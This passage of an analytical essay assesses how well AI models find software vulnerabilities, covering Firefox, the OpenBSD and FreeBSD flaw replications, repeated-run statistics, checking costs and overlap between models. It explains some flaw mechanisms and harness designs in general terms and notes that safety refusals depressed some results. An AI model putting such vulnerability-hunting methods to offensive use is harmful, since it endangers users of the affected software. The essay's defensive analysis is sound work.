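Fuzzers missed many flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code. An attacker could spend months of expert work on a single flaw, but a defender could not afford to pay experts to read all the code that closely. Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview cannot. If that is true, defenders can now cheaply find the flaws that once gave patient attackers an advantage.

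Mozilla also does not expect to see new kinds of flaws that people cannot understand. It says an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it has seen the model find. People designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about whether each was correct, and Mozilla thinks this limits how obscure a flaw can be.

Mozilla's reasoning supports Buterin's optimism mainly for defenders who can use a model close to the strongest. Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. If an attacker's model can find flaws that the defender's cannot, the attacker regains the kind of advantage that human experts had over fuzzers.

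The evidence about elite researchers also covers only flaws that the model found. Once someone has explained a flaw, it is easier to see that a person could have found it. As the LWN commenter cypherpunks2 pointed out, people may be able to understand a flaw that they would never find. A future model could thus find many flaws that today's searchers miss, even if none of those flaws are of a new kind.

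The number of flaws, though finite, can also grow, because every release adds code that may contain new ones. Mozilla plans to have models check each change as developers add it, which would help if the models catch errors at least as fast as developers make them. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that greater use of AI in programming could make code too complex for people to understand, and that the difficulty of finding flaws might then grow as fast as the tools improve, or faster. In May, Mozilla said that it had not yet found all the flaws in Firefox but was pleased with its progress.

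### Later models and releases

A stronger test of Mozilla's optimism came in the autumn, when OpenAI searched Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra adapted for security work. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that the model helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws. Mozilla assigned the severity ratings itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI also showed that 30 known bugs were more serious than earlier reports indicated.

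In one respect, these 81 flaws are better evidence than the 271 of what a defender's search leaves behind. Before Mythos Preview, Firefox had been searched with a capable model for only a few weeks. Before GPT-6 Cyber, Mozilla had been using leading models in a well-developed harness for about half a year, and OpenAI still found 45% as many high-severity flaws as Mythos Preview had. A defender that takes security seriously and has very good models can therefore still miss dozens of high-severity flaws that the next searcher could find.

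But as in the spring, more than the model changed. OpenAI brought its own researchers and methods, and some of the flaws may have been in code that Mozilla added after April. A model from a different company may also miss different flaws, even if it is no stronger.

Mozilla also kept fixing flaws at a high rate. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that many recent releases contained more security fixes and that Mozilla still uses leading models to find flaws, but they give no monthly total. Since September, Mozilla has also released Firefox more often, and it now publishes a separate entry for each bug instead of grouping its internal finds. Recent CVE counts are therefore more comparable to April's count of individual bugs than to earlier years' CVE counts. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone do not reliably measure security.

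Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Firefox 161, released on 24 November, fixed another 110, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026). Mozilla made two main releases in each of these months. If the other release in each month fixed about as many vulnerabilities, the totals would be roughly 330 in October and 220 in November.

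On that rough estimate, the monthly count has fallen from April's 423 but is still about ten times its 2025 level. Working through a backlog built up over decades would naturally lower the count, but the fall could also mean that people were searching less or that the models in use had already found most of what they could. Dozens of the repairs in Firefox 159 came from work with OpenAI's tools, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), so the count can still rise sharply when someone new starts searching with a new model.

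## OpenBSD and FreeBSD: whether many runs of weaker models find the same flaws

Mozilla's figures cannot show whether more runs of Opus 4.6 would have found more of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. A better test comes from two operating-system flaws that Anthropic showcased when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both already had patches, so outsiders could try weaker models on the old code.

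### Two old flaws and a thousand runs

OpenBSD and FreeBSD are free operating systems, used mostly on servers and network equipment. The FreeBSD flaw is a buffer overflow that had been in FreeBSD's file server for 17 years. It lets an attacker take full control of the machine by sending it a message with one part that is too long. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested models on six of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, and they consider this one the most direct memory error among them.

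The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash the machine remotely. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call it quite subtle, because three things have to go wrong together. The network code does not check where a range of numbers sent by the other machine begins, which is normally harmless. But the numbers wrap around like a car's mileage counter, so a badly chosen one can count as both too low and too high. The code then deletes the only item in a list and tries to attach a new item to the deleted one, which crashes the system.

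Mythos Preview first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Anthropic's team then started many separate runs of the model, each focused on a different file, with a short instruction to look for a vulnerability. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

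The thousand runs were spread over different files, and Carlini and colleagues do not say how many examined the file with this flaw. Mythos Preview's own success rate on the flaw is therefore unknown.

### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, published the first replication on the day of the announcement. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, reports that eight small or cheap models each recognised the FreeBSD overflow in a single reply. The models were given only the faulty function (a self-contained piece of code) and some context, such as the fact that the data came from the network. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens.

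The results on OpenBSD varied much more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, explained the whole flaw, and Kimi K2 explained most of it. The other six did worse, and one of them called the code robust. Fort concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model.

Fort's prompts often contained hints, including a suggestion to consider wraparound. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the same OpenBSD function without that hint, eight times each (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). Of the 40 answers, 32 identified the missing check but only 4 identified the wraparound. Fort's hint therefore pointed to the part of the flaw that models were most likely to miss.

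Chase Brower raised a second objection. He gave one of Fort's models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. All six flagged the faulty version every time, but only GPT-OSS-120B accepted the repaired version every time. Three models flagged the repaired code in all three runs. Those three gave the same answer whether or not the flaw was there, so their results on the faulty code are little evidence that they detected it.

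Fort replied that the surrounding system has to filter out such errors and acknowledged that results on isolated code are an upper limit on what these models would achieve searching on their own.

### Finding the flaw in a whole file

Semgrep also gave its five models the whole file, which is closer to what Mythos Preview had. No model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw in any of its eight attempts. Opus 4.6 attributed the flaw to a different function every time. Qwen 3.6-plus, a cheaper model, mentioned the right function in all eight attempts but made it the main finding only once. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 made the flaw its main finding in two of eight attempts, and no other model did so. When the same models received only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the flaw every time, so their difficulty with the whole file was in picking the flaw out from the surrounding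 code.

In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security, which also sells AI security tools, got much better results from whole files by dividing up the work. The model under test first planned how to split the file into pieces (42 for the FreeBSD file), and a separate agent then examined each piece. Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw three times but never found the OpenBSD one. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

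Opus 4.6 failed on the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's runs and succeeded in all three of Vidoc's. If the two set-ups were equally good, the three successes would all fall in Vidoc's group by chance only once in 165 times. Stricter scoring by Semgrep may explain part of the difference, but splitting the file probably helped a great deal.

| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
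|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | One function, often with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep, function | One function | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8/8 | Opus 4.6 1/8 in full, GPT-5.4 0/8 |
| Vidoc Security | Whole file, split by the model | Opus 4.6 3/3, GPT-5.4 3/3 | Opus 4.6 3/3, GPT-5.4 0/3 |
| Semgrep, file | Whole file | GPT-5.4 2/8, others 0/8 | All models 0/8 in full |
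| David and Gervais | Whole file, tools for reading code | GPT-5.5 3/3, Claude Opus 1/3, Kimi K2 0/3 | All models 0/3 |

David and Gervais found that models usually failed by settling early on another plausible mistake in the file. Across all six flaws, their three models succeeded in 6 of 54 attempts. They call their Claude model Opus 4.7 but list an identifier dated May 2025, so they may have tested an older model, and the result may understate what the Claude models then available could do. Kimi K2, which recognised the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's isolated code, missed it in all three attempts on the whole file.

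Niels Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, reported another success. His article *finding zero days with any model* (2026), published on the site of the internet registry APNIC, describes a harness in which one agent directs others and keeps a journal of the investigation. With Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus 4.6, the harness identified the flaw by reading the code. But Provos knew where the flaw was and pointed the harness at it, so the result shows that Sonnet 4.6 could understand the flaw, not that it would have found it among all of OpenBSD's files.

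A week after the first test, Fort answered the critics with a scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model summarises the file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. *System Over Model* reports that six models given the whole FreeBSD file each found the flaw in at least one of three runs, and two found it in all three. Five of the six made no false report on the repaired version. The prompts concentrated on common memory errors, which made them well suited to finding this flaw.

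The scanner then checked about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, in ten hours. It found real, unreported bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. Fort's experiments with the scanner cost under $100 in total. This is good evidence that cheap models can find some old flaws in a very large codebase. Fort also scanned the OpenBSD kernel but does not report finding the 27-year-old flaw.

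### What repetition can do in theory

Suppose that each run has a probability p of finding a particular flaw. One run misses it with probability 1 − p, and k independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one run finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 0.2% chance of finding a flaw in one run, it has about an 86% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 independent runs. More runs don't help if the model has no chance of finding the flaw in any one of them.

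In a large codebase, p is the chance that a run examines the right code multiplied by the chance that the model then recognises the flaw. If a model recognises the flaw half the time but has a one in 250 chance of examining the right code, p is 0.2%. A defender can cheaply raise the chance of examining the right code by sending a run to every file. The chance of recognising the flaw depends on the model and on how the harness presents the code.

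People disagreed in April about whether p is ever zero. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) compared security to the puzzles that some cryptocurrency networks use, where every guess has the same tiny chance of being right and the side with the most computing power usually wins. Breunig's argument, which Willison (2026) quotes, is based on AISI's finding that Mythos Preview did better the more tokens it used. If the model keeps finding exploits for as long as someone pays, a defender has to spend more on the search than attackers do.

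The programmer antirez objected that repeated runs of one model on the same code eventually produce the same lines of reasoning, after which the model's intelligence is the limit. On this view, a weak model could run forever without understanding the OpenBSD flaw. It may report the missing check or the wraparound, because such mistakes are common, without working out how they combine. A somewhat better model guesses less, so it may report nothing.

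Semgrep's results fit this description fairly well. Most answers described parts of the flaw but missed the wraparound that connects them, and Opus 4.6 did worse than the cheaper Qwen model when given the whole file. But Opus 4.6 explained the flaw in full once in Semgrep's test on the isolated function and three times in Vidoc's test, so its p is clearly above zero even though it is weaker than Mythos Preview.

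The small models had far too few runs to show whether many more would find the same flaws. Eight failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 31%, and three failures rule out only rates above 63%. Showing that a model's success rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 failed runs, but each model had at most eight runs in the OpenBSD tests.

How many of the remaining flaws repeated runs can find depends on whether p is small or zero. In the worked example at the beginning, the weak model found one of the 100 hard flaws. If it had a 1% chance of finding each flaw in each run, 100 independent runs would find about 63 of them. If it always found the same flaw and could never find the other 99, 100 runs would still find only one.

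Most real collections of flaws probably include some that a model can find and some that it can't, so the average success rate can keep rising with more runs while some flaws are never found. For example, if a program has 100 flaws, a model's chance of finding each one in a single run might be 10% for 50 of them, 1% for 30 and zero for 20.

| Runs | Found of the 50 at 10% | Found of the 30 at 1% | Found of the 20 at zero | Total |
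|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 43.9 | 5.5 | 0 | 49.4 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 19.0 | 0 | 69.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 80.0 |

Someone who stopped at 100 runs would have seen only improvement, with no sign of the limit at 80 flaws. Putting the average success rate of 5.3% into the formula would be even more misleading, because it predicts more than 99 flaws after 100 runs, when the true figure is 69.

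### What repetition does in practice

A rerun of Fort's scanner shows that a single attempt can be misleading. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar had two open-weight models small enough for a single consumer graphics card search about 50 FreeBSD files. Neither reported the 17-year-old flaw. Gemma 4 31B described a length check that the code does not contain. GPT-OSS-20B noticed the overflow, but its three reviews disagreed and the scanner dropped the finding. When clearbluejar repeated the failed steps on that file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20B's finding survived 11 of 14 reviews.

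*HoF-Bench* tested more broadly, giving ten cheap models the right files for 95 flaws. Each model found about 12 to 20 more flaws in four passes than in one. But a model's passes on the same flaw succeeded or failed together more often than independent runs would, so the simple formula overestimates the benefit of repeated runs. In the main set-up, all ten models missed 11 flaws in all four passes. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C, the language of the OpenBSD and FreeBSD kernels.

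The most favourable result for running a cheaper model many times comes from IBM Research. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) used rules derived from past flaws to pick out 8,115 suspicious places in Pillow, an image-processing library, and had GPT-5 mini judge each place ten times. The ten runs combined reported 97% to 99% of what GPT-5.5 and two other newer models each reported in one run. However, they cost about $1,610, while one run of GPT-5.5 cost about $900. No one confirmed that the reported flaws were real.

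Wu and colleagues also checked the runs against 21 real flaws that became public after that version of Pillow was released. A typical run found one, and the ten runs together found four. Sixteen of the 21 never reached the model, mostly because the rules did not select the code that contained them. For those 16, p was zero because of the harness, so a stronger model in the same harness would have missed them too.

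Giving both sides a larger token budget does not remove the stronger model's advantage. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at AISI gave successive generations of models far more tokens than tests usually allow. The extra tokens improved results on hacking and other tasks, but newer models usually got further with large budgets and solved harder tasks.

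McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total cost. The shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the model works step by step in a persistent environment, such as repairing software. Searching for a flaw by running and altering a program is this kind of task, so a thousand short runs may work much less well than fewer long ones.

### The cost of checking

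Everyone who replicated Anthropic's discoveries already knew what the flaw was, so they could tell at once which run had succeeded. Without that knowledge, a defender has to pick the correct report out of all the wrong ones. When clearbluejar read the 30 findings that Gemma's first run had approved, only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw being sought.

Fort's scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel left hundreds of findings after the automatic reviews. Fort examined only the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest, so the rest may include real flaws.

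Repetition can make this worse, because false reports vary more from run to run than true ones. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) repeated the same scans of JavaScript code five times. Of the known flaws that models found, 85% appeared in every run, but only 14% of the other reports did. Going from one run to five increased the number of known flaws found by at most 18%, while the other reports rose from about 71 to 161. Some of those other reports may have been real flaws missing from the reference list, but someone would still have to check them.

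The cost of finding one flaw can be written down roughly. If a run costs c and produces f false alarms, and each false alarm costs h to check, then finding a flaw costs on average

(c + f × h) / p,

because it takes 1/p runs on average to find it. With invented but plausible numbers, checking can reverse the comparison between a cheap model and a strong one.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
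| Chance of success per run | 0.2% | 2% |
| Cost per run | $1 | $20 |
| False alarms per run | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cost per flaw found, if checking is free | $500 | $1,000 |
| Cost per flaw found, at $50 per false alarm | $13,000 | $1,250 |

An automatic crash test lets people check bug reports with almost no effort. AddressSanitizer, for example, stops a program as soon as it uses memory incorrectly. If a model has to supply an input that triggers AddressSanitizer, mistaken reports can be rejected without anyone reading them. Carlini and colleagues credit the tool with keeping false alarms out of Opus 4.6's Firefox reports, which all described real bugs, though most were not vulnerabilities.

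The tests also work only when something visible goes wrong. A flaw that lets one user read another's files may not cause a crash. When Wu and colleagues ran such checks on 2,125 findings from 14 projects, they rejected 1,099 and obtained direct evidence for 644. They had only an argument from the code for the remaining 382.

Building the test can take skill too. Provos's harness could not start a copy of OpenBSD, so at first it could not confirm the flaw. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 towards a small test of the one function, which narrowed the trigger to two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion. Next, he had the model crash a complete system. Provos has since built this step-by-step approach into the harness. An investigation with the harness costs about $30 using Sonnet 4.6 or $150 using Opus 4.6.

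clearbluejar used a cheaper filter, an added stage in which the same model had to trace whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5, and when clearbluejar fed in the 17-year-old flaw, the filter kept it in all five runs. A person still had to read the remaining findings.

### When cheap runs can replace a stronger model

Running inexpensive models repeatedly is a good way to find the FreeBSD flaw. A model can recognise it from one short function, a crash can confirm it, and even models that miss it once often find it on the next attempt. A defender could have found it for very little money by sending every file to small open-weight models several times.

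The OpenBSD flaw was harder to find. Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, found it reliably only when the harness divided the file into small pieces. GPT-5.4, also a leading model at the time, did not find it even when the file was divided. So a defender whose models were two months behind could have removed both flaws, but only by choosing the right model and examining the right file in enough detail. Nobody has shown that a defender with only small models could have removed the OpenBSD flaw, however much it spent.

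Attackers can also use better harnesses and more runs. Whether this restores the stronger model's lead depends on whether stronger or weaker models gain more from them. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested models on one company's code, replacing a minimal prompt with detailed instructions and a map of how the code's functions connect. The number of flaws found, weighted by severity, rose by between 20% and 86% for three weaker models, with the weakest gaining most. It rose by 2% for GPT-5.5, the strongest model they tested in this way, which is within normal variation between runs.

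If that pattern holds elsewhere, good harnesses narrow the gap even when both sides have them. It may not hold for flaws as subtle as OpenBSD's, where the weaker models failed at the reasoning as well as at knowing where to look.

FreeBSD also provides a real case in which two searchers found the same number of flaws, but different ones. FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026, by AISLE's count in Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*. Three credited Carlini at Anthropic, using Claude, and three others credited AISLE. A defender that had fixed only the flaws AISLE found would still have had the ones Anthropic found in its code.

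## Controlled comparisons: how far the findings of different models overlap

Anthropic and AISLE found different flaws in FreeBSD, but they used different models, harnesses and budgets, any of which could explain the difference. Several experiments in 2026 had multiple models search the same code under more similar conditions.

### Three models in one harness

Echo, a company that sells open-source software it has hardened against attack, reported the lowest overlap. Its announcement appears in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). Echo ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on the same three projects (two Java libraries and a JavaScript package) in the same harness. The models produced 446 findings. Mitchell's *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (2026) reports that Echo then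 removed duplicates, false positives, issues that no attacker could reach and behaviour that the developers had documented. That left 121 distinct potential issues. A single model found 100 of them, two models found 20, and all three found one.

The models made 143 finds in total, or about 48 each, counting an issue once for every model that found it. On average, any two models shared about 8 finds, an overlap of about 16%. A defender who ran one of these models once and fixed everything it found would have left about 84% of another model's finds unfixed.

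Echo has an interest in this result because it also sells a product that runs several models. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that Echo tried to exploit only the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical, so its checks were incomplete. Of these issues, 31 kept their rating, 11 were exploitable but did far less damage than the model had claimed, and the exploits for the other 13 failed. GLM-5.3, one of the three models in the test, wrote the exploits, so some of the 13 failures may reflect its limits.

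The models also differed on what counts as a flaw. GLM-5.3 rated one issue in the JavaScript package critical and Mythos 5.1 rated it high, but GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo's checks put its severity at low. In a count of finds, an issue that a model detected but dismissed can look the same as one it missed.

Agreement between the models did not guarantee that a finding was sound. All three raised 8 of the original findings, and Echo's filter removed 7 of those.

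### How much a model agrees with itself

Two runs of the same model also produce different lists of flaws, so a low overlap between models does not by itself show that they have different abilities. Echo ran each model once per project, so it did not control for this variation. Other researchers have measured how much repeated runs vary.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* repeatedly scanned ten small applications with five set-ups of Claude models. Of the 161 reports outside the list of known flaws, 80 appeared in only one of a set-up's five scans. Two scans by the same set-up still shared about 54% of these extra reports on average, because the reports that recurred made up much of every scan. For the known flaws, the overlap was about 96%. The scoring was lenient, since a model got credit for naming the right type of flaw even if it pointed to the wrong line.

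Repeated reports of a flaw can be wrong. In one of Snyk's applications, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could slip commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and never ran it. In another application, all 25 runs reported a flaw of the same type that was probably real. Snyk's own scanner, which had supplied the list of known flaws, had missed it.

On larger programs, the overlap between repeated runs mostly falls between Snyk's two figures. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini ten times on Pillow and got 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 model configurations twice each and counted only flaws that an outside check had confirmed. The table converts the published counts into the average share of one search's findings that the other search also found.

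| Study | Searches compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk, known flaws | Two runs of one model | About 96% |
| Snyk, other reports | Two runs of one model | 54% |
| Wu and colleagues | Two runs of one model | 76% |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde | Two runs of one model | 52% to 91%, depending on the model |
| Echo | One run each of two models | 16% |

The findings of Echo's different models overlapped far less than those from repeated runs of a single model usually do. The difference is just as large when three searches are compared. In an average set of three runs on Pillow, about 29% of the findings came from only one run, while in Echo's test 83% came from only one model. Chance variation between runs could explain Echo's result only if its harness made runs vary much more than these other harnesses did.

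*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave the same results in three identical rounds of searching website plugins, and that for most models, finding the known flaw was comparable to a coin flip. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, estimates in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) that one run of its early set-up found only about half of what several runs found together. A single run tended to find the simpler flaws.

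### Different places or different abilities

Wu and colleagues' harness gave every run the same list of suspicious places to judge. Echo's models had to decide for themselves where to look, which leaves more room for disagreement. For example, Echo researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith about a flaw in the JavaScript package that let 512 bytes of bad input crash any service that used the package to add files to an archive. Mythos 5.1 found the flaw. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack, so neither failure shows that the model could not have recognised the flaw.

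Two models agree more when they have to examine the same material for the same purpose. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of how well AI models check work for errors, had two different models each review the same material with the same instructions. Together they caught 85 of 150 known errors, 35 of which both models caught. That overlap of about 58% is within the table's range for two runs of one model. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ from searching a whole program, but it suggests that much of Echo's disagreement came from the models looking in different places.

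The instructions alone can change what a model finds. In *Beyond Fable*, Karsten Nohl of the security consultancy SRLabs tested Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and two small open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, on a banking application and a voting application. In one experiment, Qwen searched for flaws using instructions written by either Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. With Fable 5's narrower instructions, Qwen found several flaws that were known to be hard. With Opus 4.8's broader ones, it found more flaws overall, including a way to stuff the ballot in the voting application, but missed some of the hard ones.

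Nohl's four models together reported 53 categories of flaw, but only two appeared in all four models' reports. Nohl did not check every finding, however, and Gemma searched only the banking application. Each model also received instructions suited to its ability. Opus 4.6 got a general directive, for example, while the small models got six separate tasks with exact file names. The low overlap therefore can't be attributed to the models alone.

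Guillardoy and Nickels (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*, describe a similar effect at Okta, a company that makes login software. They ran both Mythos Preview and a cyber version of GPT-5.5 through four harnesses, each with a different sequence of steps, and found that different sequences tend to find different types of flaws. They give no figures for the overlap.

Japan AISI's *AI Models Differ in the Vulnerabilities They Find!* describes a test in which three models reported similar numbers of issues, but not all the same ones. Japan AISI, a government institute and the counterpart to the UK's AISI, ran three publicly available models once each on one piece of software in July 2026. They reported 15, 13 and 13 issues, and the first model's extra two may come only from splitting similar problems into separate reports. One model's list included the risk that a screen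 or report could display unsafe content, and another's included a function that could let someone reset the data. Japan AISI does not name the models or count the issues they shared, so the test illustrates that findings can differ but does not measure how far they overlap.

In the same test, safety controls blocked some of the models' output. These refusals look like misses in the results, although an attacker with unrestricted access to the same models would not face them. This matters for any comparison that includes the public versions of closed models.

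### What a stronger model finds beyond a weaker one

Echo's three models are all strong, and none of them led on every project. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is more useful for comparing a clearly stronger model with a weaker one. Anthropic gave 45 agents (copies of a model that can use tools) their own virtual computers and told them all to find flaws in the same 15 open-source projects. The agents divided up the work on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The 45 agents found 266 flaws when running on Mythos Preview and 41 when running on Opus 4.8.

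If the owners had repaired all 41 flaws that Opus 4.8 found, at least 225 of the 266 that Mythos Preview found would have remained, because the two sets can share at most 41.

The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 could be partly due to how many tokens their agents used. Mythos Preview's agents found flaws at a roughly constant rate over 27 million tokens, so a shorter search would have found fewer. Anthropic's text doesn't give a token total for Opus 4.8. Its agents matched Mythos Preview's rate if they used only about 4 million tokens, but if they used 27 million, Mythos Preview's agents found more than six times as many flaws per token.

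*DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) tested 25 combinations of model and reasoning effort on the same 50 files, for which people had judged 231 findings to be real. Vercel, a web-hosting company that also offers a scanning tool, published the results with the cost of each search. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol on a high setting, found 71 in its median run, for $56. The open-weight Kimi K3 found 34 for $12, and GLM-5.2 found 20 for $11.

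Subtracting the weaker model's count from the stronger model's again gives a minimum for the flaws left to find. If a defender had repaired every flaw Kimi K3 found, GPT-5.6 Sol would still have found at least 37 others. If the defender had used GLM-5.2, it would have found at least 51. On a medium setting that cost $18, closer to what was spent on Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol found only 49 flaws in total, which lowers the minimum after Kimi K3's repairs to 15. The actual numbers are probably higher, because the weaker model probably found some flaws that the stronger one missed.

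*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a smaller test by a programmer who writes the blog I've done some things, measured the overlap in the other direction, starting with nine flaws that Mythos had found. The programmer gave other models the right file for each flaw, without a hint. GPT-5.5 and two open-weight models, MiMo and Gemma 4, each found four of the nine. A defender who ran one of these models once would have missed five of the flaws that Mythos found. Crashes during the test gave Gemma extra attempts, and nine flaws are too few to give a precise rate. The set also favours the weaker models, because it includes only flaws that Opus could recognise when pointed directly at them.

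### Estimating what every search missed

Anthropic also had separate Mythos Preview agents search the 15 projects without a forum, each covering an assigned part of a project's core code. These agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The 45 cooperating agents, which used the same model in a search about four times as large, found only 12 of those 21.

These numbers suit the capture-recapture formula from the first section. About half of the cooperating agents' 266 flaws were outside the core code, which leaves roughly 133 within it. The estimated total for the core code is then

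21 × 133 / 12 ≈ 230.

Together the two searches found 142 of an estimated 230 or so flaws, which would leave about 90 undiscovered. Because the smaller search found only 21 flaws, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 180 to 360.

Both searches used Mythos Preview, so the estimate leaves out any flaw that this model cannot recognise. The cooperating agents searched wherever they expected to find flaws most easily and specialised in particular types, while the separate agents had to search the places they were given. This difference probably reduced the number of flaws that both groups found, which pushes the estimate up.

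Echo's test has three searches, so it needs a different formula, the Chao estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao. It uses the number of flaws that exactly one search found and the number that exactly two found to estimate how many no search found. Suppose a program has N flaws and each of three independent searches has the same probability p of finding any one of them. The expected numbers are

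- found by no search: N(1 − p)³
- found by exactly one: 3Np(1 − p)²
- found by exactly two: 3Np²(1 − p)

Squaring the second number and dividing by the third gives 3N(1 − p)³, which is three times the first. The unknown p and N have dropped out, and the number of missed flaws can be estimated from the other two counts. The estimator is usually written with the factors (2/3) and 1/2 separate, so for Echo

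N ≈ 121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 290.

By this estimate, all three models missed about 167 issues, more than the 121 they found. If they had found nearly every issue, they would have kept finding the same ones, and far more than 20 would have been found by two models.

False positives inflate the estimate. Different models seldom report the same one, so most count as single finds, and the formula squares the number of single finds. Of the 55 issues that Echo tried to exploit, 13 (about 24%) did not work. If the same share of all 121 issues were false, and all the false ones were single finds, 71 single finds would remain and the estimated total would fall from about 290 to about 176. Failing to match two reports of the same flaw also inflates the estimate, because it turns one shared find into two single ones. Cloudflare found this matching so hard that it built separate agents for it.

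The estimate is lower when some flaws are harder than others, as with the two-search formula. *QuiLL* (2025) tested older models on known flaws and found that some flaws were explained correctly by nearly all the models and others by none.

For Pillow, the estimator gives a total of about 208 findings from an average set of three runs, but the ten GPT-5 mini runs found 243, and further runs might have found more. The estimate is therefore at least 35 findings too low, and it cannot include any that GPT-5 mini would never report.

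For Echo, the two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The 290 is best read as a sign that three single runs left many issues behind, not as a count of the flaws in those projects. Cloudflare does not claim to know what share of flaws it misses, but it tracks whether new runs find new flaws, and they still do.

### What a defender gains by combining models

Reviewing with two different models usually catches more errors than running one model twice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the same model caught 43% of the known errors, while one review by each of two models caught 57%. The two models would have caught more if their misses had been independent, so they tended to miss the same errors. A defender facing a stronger attacker needs to know how much combining models reduces the number of flaws that attacker can find. The study does not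 measure this, because it included no reviewer much stronger than the others.

Echo's counts give a rough estimate of the overlap. Repairing what one of its models found would have removed about 16% of another model's finds, and repairing what two of them found would have removed about 30% of the third's. The remaining 70% is probably somewhat too high because it includes false positives, but correcting for those would still leave about 62%.

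Many models searching repeatedly do much better. Galea Curmi and Wilde's 24 configurations, with two runs each, found 265 confirmed security flaws in total. The best of them, GLM-5.3, found 160. There were only 38 flaws that only one model found. If a defender had run all the models but one and repaired what they found, an attacker using the remaining model would therefore have had at most 38 flaws left. For GLM-5.3, that is at most 24% of the 160 it found.

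This is the best evidence so far that a defender can make up for what individual models miss by using many models. It doesn't cover an attacker whose model is stronger than any of the defender's. Such a model might find flaws that all 24 configurations missed, which are not among the 265.

Weaker models find some flaws that stronger ones miss. In Nohl's test, 14 genuine flaws were each found by only one model, and the two small models that ran on a laptop found 5 of them. Gemma noticed that permission checks had been disabled in five parts of the banking application, which Opus 4.6 missed. In the invented example in the first section, the weak model alone found only about 3% of all the flaws that the two models found. That figure is not directly comparable with Nohl's, which is a share of only the flaws found by a single model, but the example probably understates what a weaker model adds.

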